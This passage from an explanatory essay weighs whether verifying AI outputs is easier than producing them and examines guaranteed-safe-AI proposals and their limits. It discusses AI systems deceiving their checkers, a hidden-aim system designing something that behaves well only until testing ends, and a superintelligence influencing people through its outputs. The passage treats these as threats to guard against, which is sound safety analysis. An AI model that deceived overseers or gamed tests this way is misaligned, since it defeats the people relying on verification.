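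Critics objected that a system might try to deceive its checkers. An unintentional error in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for 11 years, and a deliberate error could be harder to find. Christiano answered that designing a useless chip that passes for a good one is apparently much harder than designing a good chip. He added that recognising an argument against the bad chip is easier than designing the bad chip. Checking works best if someone else is looking for the flaw and can explain it.

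John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, doubts that checking is usually easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says he believes that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would find a defect that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He thinks companies have little reason to fix these defects because buyers don't know what to look for.

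Wentworth and Christiano had argued at length about one such product, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It cools the air in front of it and blows hot air out of a window, and warm air leaks into the house through gaps elsewhere to replace the air that leaves. A buyer standing in front of the machine feels the cold air and concludes that it works well. Unlike Yudkowsky's medieval observers, this buyer may know all the physics but not think to apply it.

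Asking for a proof does not remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. The proof must contain assumptions about those values, and he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are correct. He makes a similar point about buying software from a contractor. Formal verification could show that the code does what he wants, but writing down what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the code.

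One commenter noted that many intelligent people disagree about whether questions usually have easily verified answers. Distinguishing between the kinds of output resolves much of this disagreement.

For theorems, Christiano is right about the proof, even if its author is hostile. A kernel can check the proof without anyone having to trust the author, and the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on events in the world. Wentworth's doubt applies only to the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. But a checked result can still be dangerous to publish. Suppose a restricted AI finds a fast way to factor large numbers and proves that it works. Anyone could check its answers by multiplying, as with Cole's factors, but criminals could also rely on the method to break much of the encryption on the internet.

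For fully specified artefacts, checking is again easier than designing, as long as the specification is easier to write than the artefact. This is true of sorting, where two short conditions cover any routine. It is often false of an app that has to please its users. Security is also difficult, because the specification has to anticipate what attackers will try. A theorem can move between categories depending on how it is used. A mathematician can believe OpenAI's result that finding approximate solutions to the closest vector problem is hard, but a cryptographer who relies on it also has to ask whether it covers the keys that people use. Hardness results of this type concern the worst cases, while encryption needs randomly chosen keys to be hard to break.

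Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for drugs and machines, though it proves less than he needs. Christiano's examples depend on experiments, and people can learn from an experiment without foreseeing its result. Surgeons began using general anaesthetics in the 1840s, long before anyone could explain in detail how they work. The clinical trial of torcetrapib revealed a danger that the drug's effect on cholesterol had not. So an output can rely on facts that people do not know and still be safe to adopt after testing.

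Testing works only when the harm appears quickly, affects few people and stops when they stop using the product. Torcetrapib killed people in its trial, but the trial ended the danger. CFCs were in use for decades before anyone noticed the problem. Yudkowsky worries about technologies that could cause a catastrophe the first time they fail, which cannot be tested in an ordinary trial. A system with a hidden aim might also design something that behaves well until the trial is over. Neither a certificate for part of the design nor a good record in tests would rule that out.

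### Guaranteed safe AI

A reader of Wentworth's post suggested that an AI should have to construct a proof along with its work, and another noted the resemblance to the research agenda of David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues described that approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what its designers are uncertain about.
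- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

Let $W$ be the set of possible worlds that the model allows, and let $\pi$ be the AI's way of choosing actions. A typical guarantee would be

$$P_w(\text{the specification holds} \mid \pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

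where $\varepsilon$ is a small risk that people have decided to accept.

As a small example, suppose that an AI controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank. The world model states that the pipe delivers at most 4 litres a second, that the level sensor is accurate, and that the valve shuts within two seconds of a signal. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the AI always sends the signal when the level reaches 90 litres, the highest possible level is

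$$90 + 2 \times 4 = 98 \text{ litres}$$

This sum is a certificate. Nobody has to know how the AI controls the valve the rest of the time, so its other decisions can be as strange as those of an endgame tablebase. But if the pipe can deliver 6 litres a second, the world model is wrong and the level can reach 102. The tank can then overflow even though the sum is correct.

The proposal suits restricted AI well in one respect, because the system that searches for a controller doesn't need information about its overseers, and they don't need to understand its reasoning. The difficulty is instead in the world model and the specification, which contain little about people for the tank but would both contain a human model for a transit system or a medicine. The searching system would then learn some of that human model from the specification.

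Andrew Dickson set out the main criticisms in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the world is only as reliable as the model it rests on. Some proponents hope to prove that a machine will never make a dangerous biological agent, but that would require a model of how substances affect the human body that is far more detailed than biology can supply. Even if the model's laws were perfect, someone would have to measure the starting conditions accurately. A proof also cannot show that a physical machine still matches its description, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

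These criticisms are strong against any promise to prove that an AI is safe in general, but weaker against limited uses. Engineers already use simple models of valves and bridges and allow a margin for error. The tank's designers could assume a flow of 5 litres a second, which gives exactly 100 litres, or signal earlier. They could also add a monitor that shuts off the water whenever the level rises faster than the model permits. Such a monitor helps if it detects the problem in time and shutting down is safe, as it is for a tank but not for an aircraft in flight.

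By late 2026 the three components were at very different stages. Proof-writing had advanced greatly, with Claude writing 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and con-leche provided a formally verified kernel for checking the results. But the celebrated proofs of 2026 were about numbers, groups, shapes and algorithms, so they needed neither a world model nor a specification of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed around the same three components. Faster provers make such programmes cheaper to run, but they do not check whether a model of a hospital or a power grid is missing something.

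### When checking suffices

Accepting a certificate is enough for safe use if all of these conditions hold:

1. The checker is sound, and people use exactly the output that it checked.
2. Someone who knows the subject and the formal language has read the statement, with its definitions, and agrees that it says what they meant.
3. The specification covers every effect that matters in the intended use, including speed, leaks of information and misuse by others.
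4. If the output acts on the physical world, the world model is accurate enough under the conditions of use, or something safe happens when it fails.

When people only want to know whether a theorem is true, the last condition does not apply and the third is usually easy to meet. Leaving the proof unread is also safer in one respect. Yudkowsky warns that a system much smarter than people could probably influence them through any output they look at. If people choose the question and see only whether the kernel accepts the proof, the system can pass them at most one bit. A long explanation gives it many more opportunities to influence them. People who want to understand the proof have to give up some of this protection or have someone else write the explanation.

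A sorting routine and a well-understood controller for a tank can both meet all four conditions. When they do, unreadable code is as safe for users as readable code, although engineers may still want to understand it so they can change it later.

A new drug fails the third and fourth conditions, because nobody can list everything it might do in the body or model the body accurately enough to find out. A restricted AI could give chemists a certificate that a molecule fits a protein in their model, which would help them decide what to make first. They would still have to test it on cells, then on animals, and then on a small number of volunteers, with doctors ready to stop the trial.
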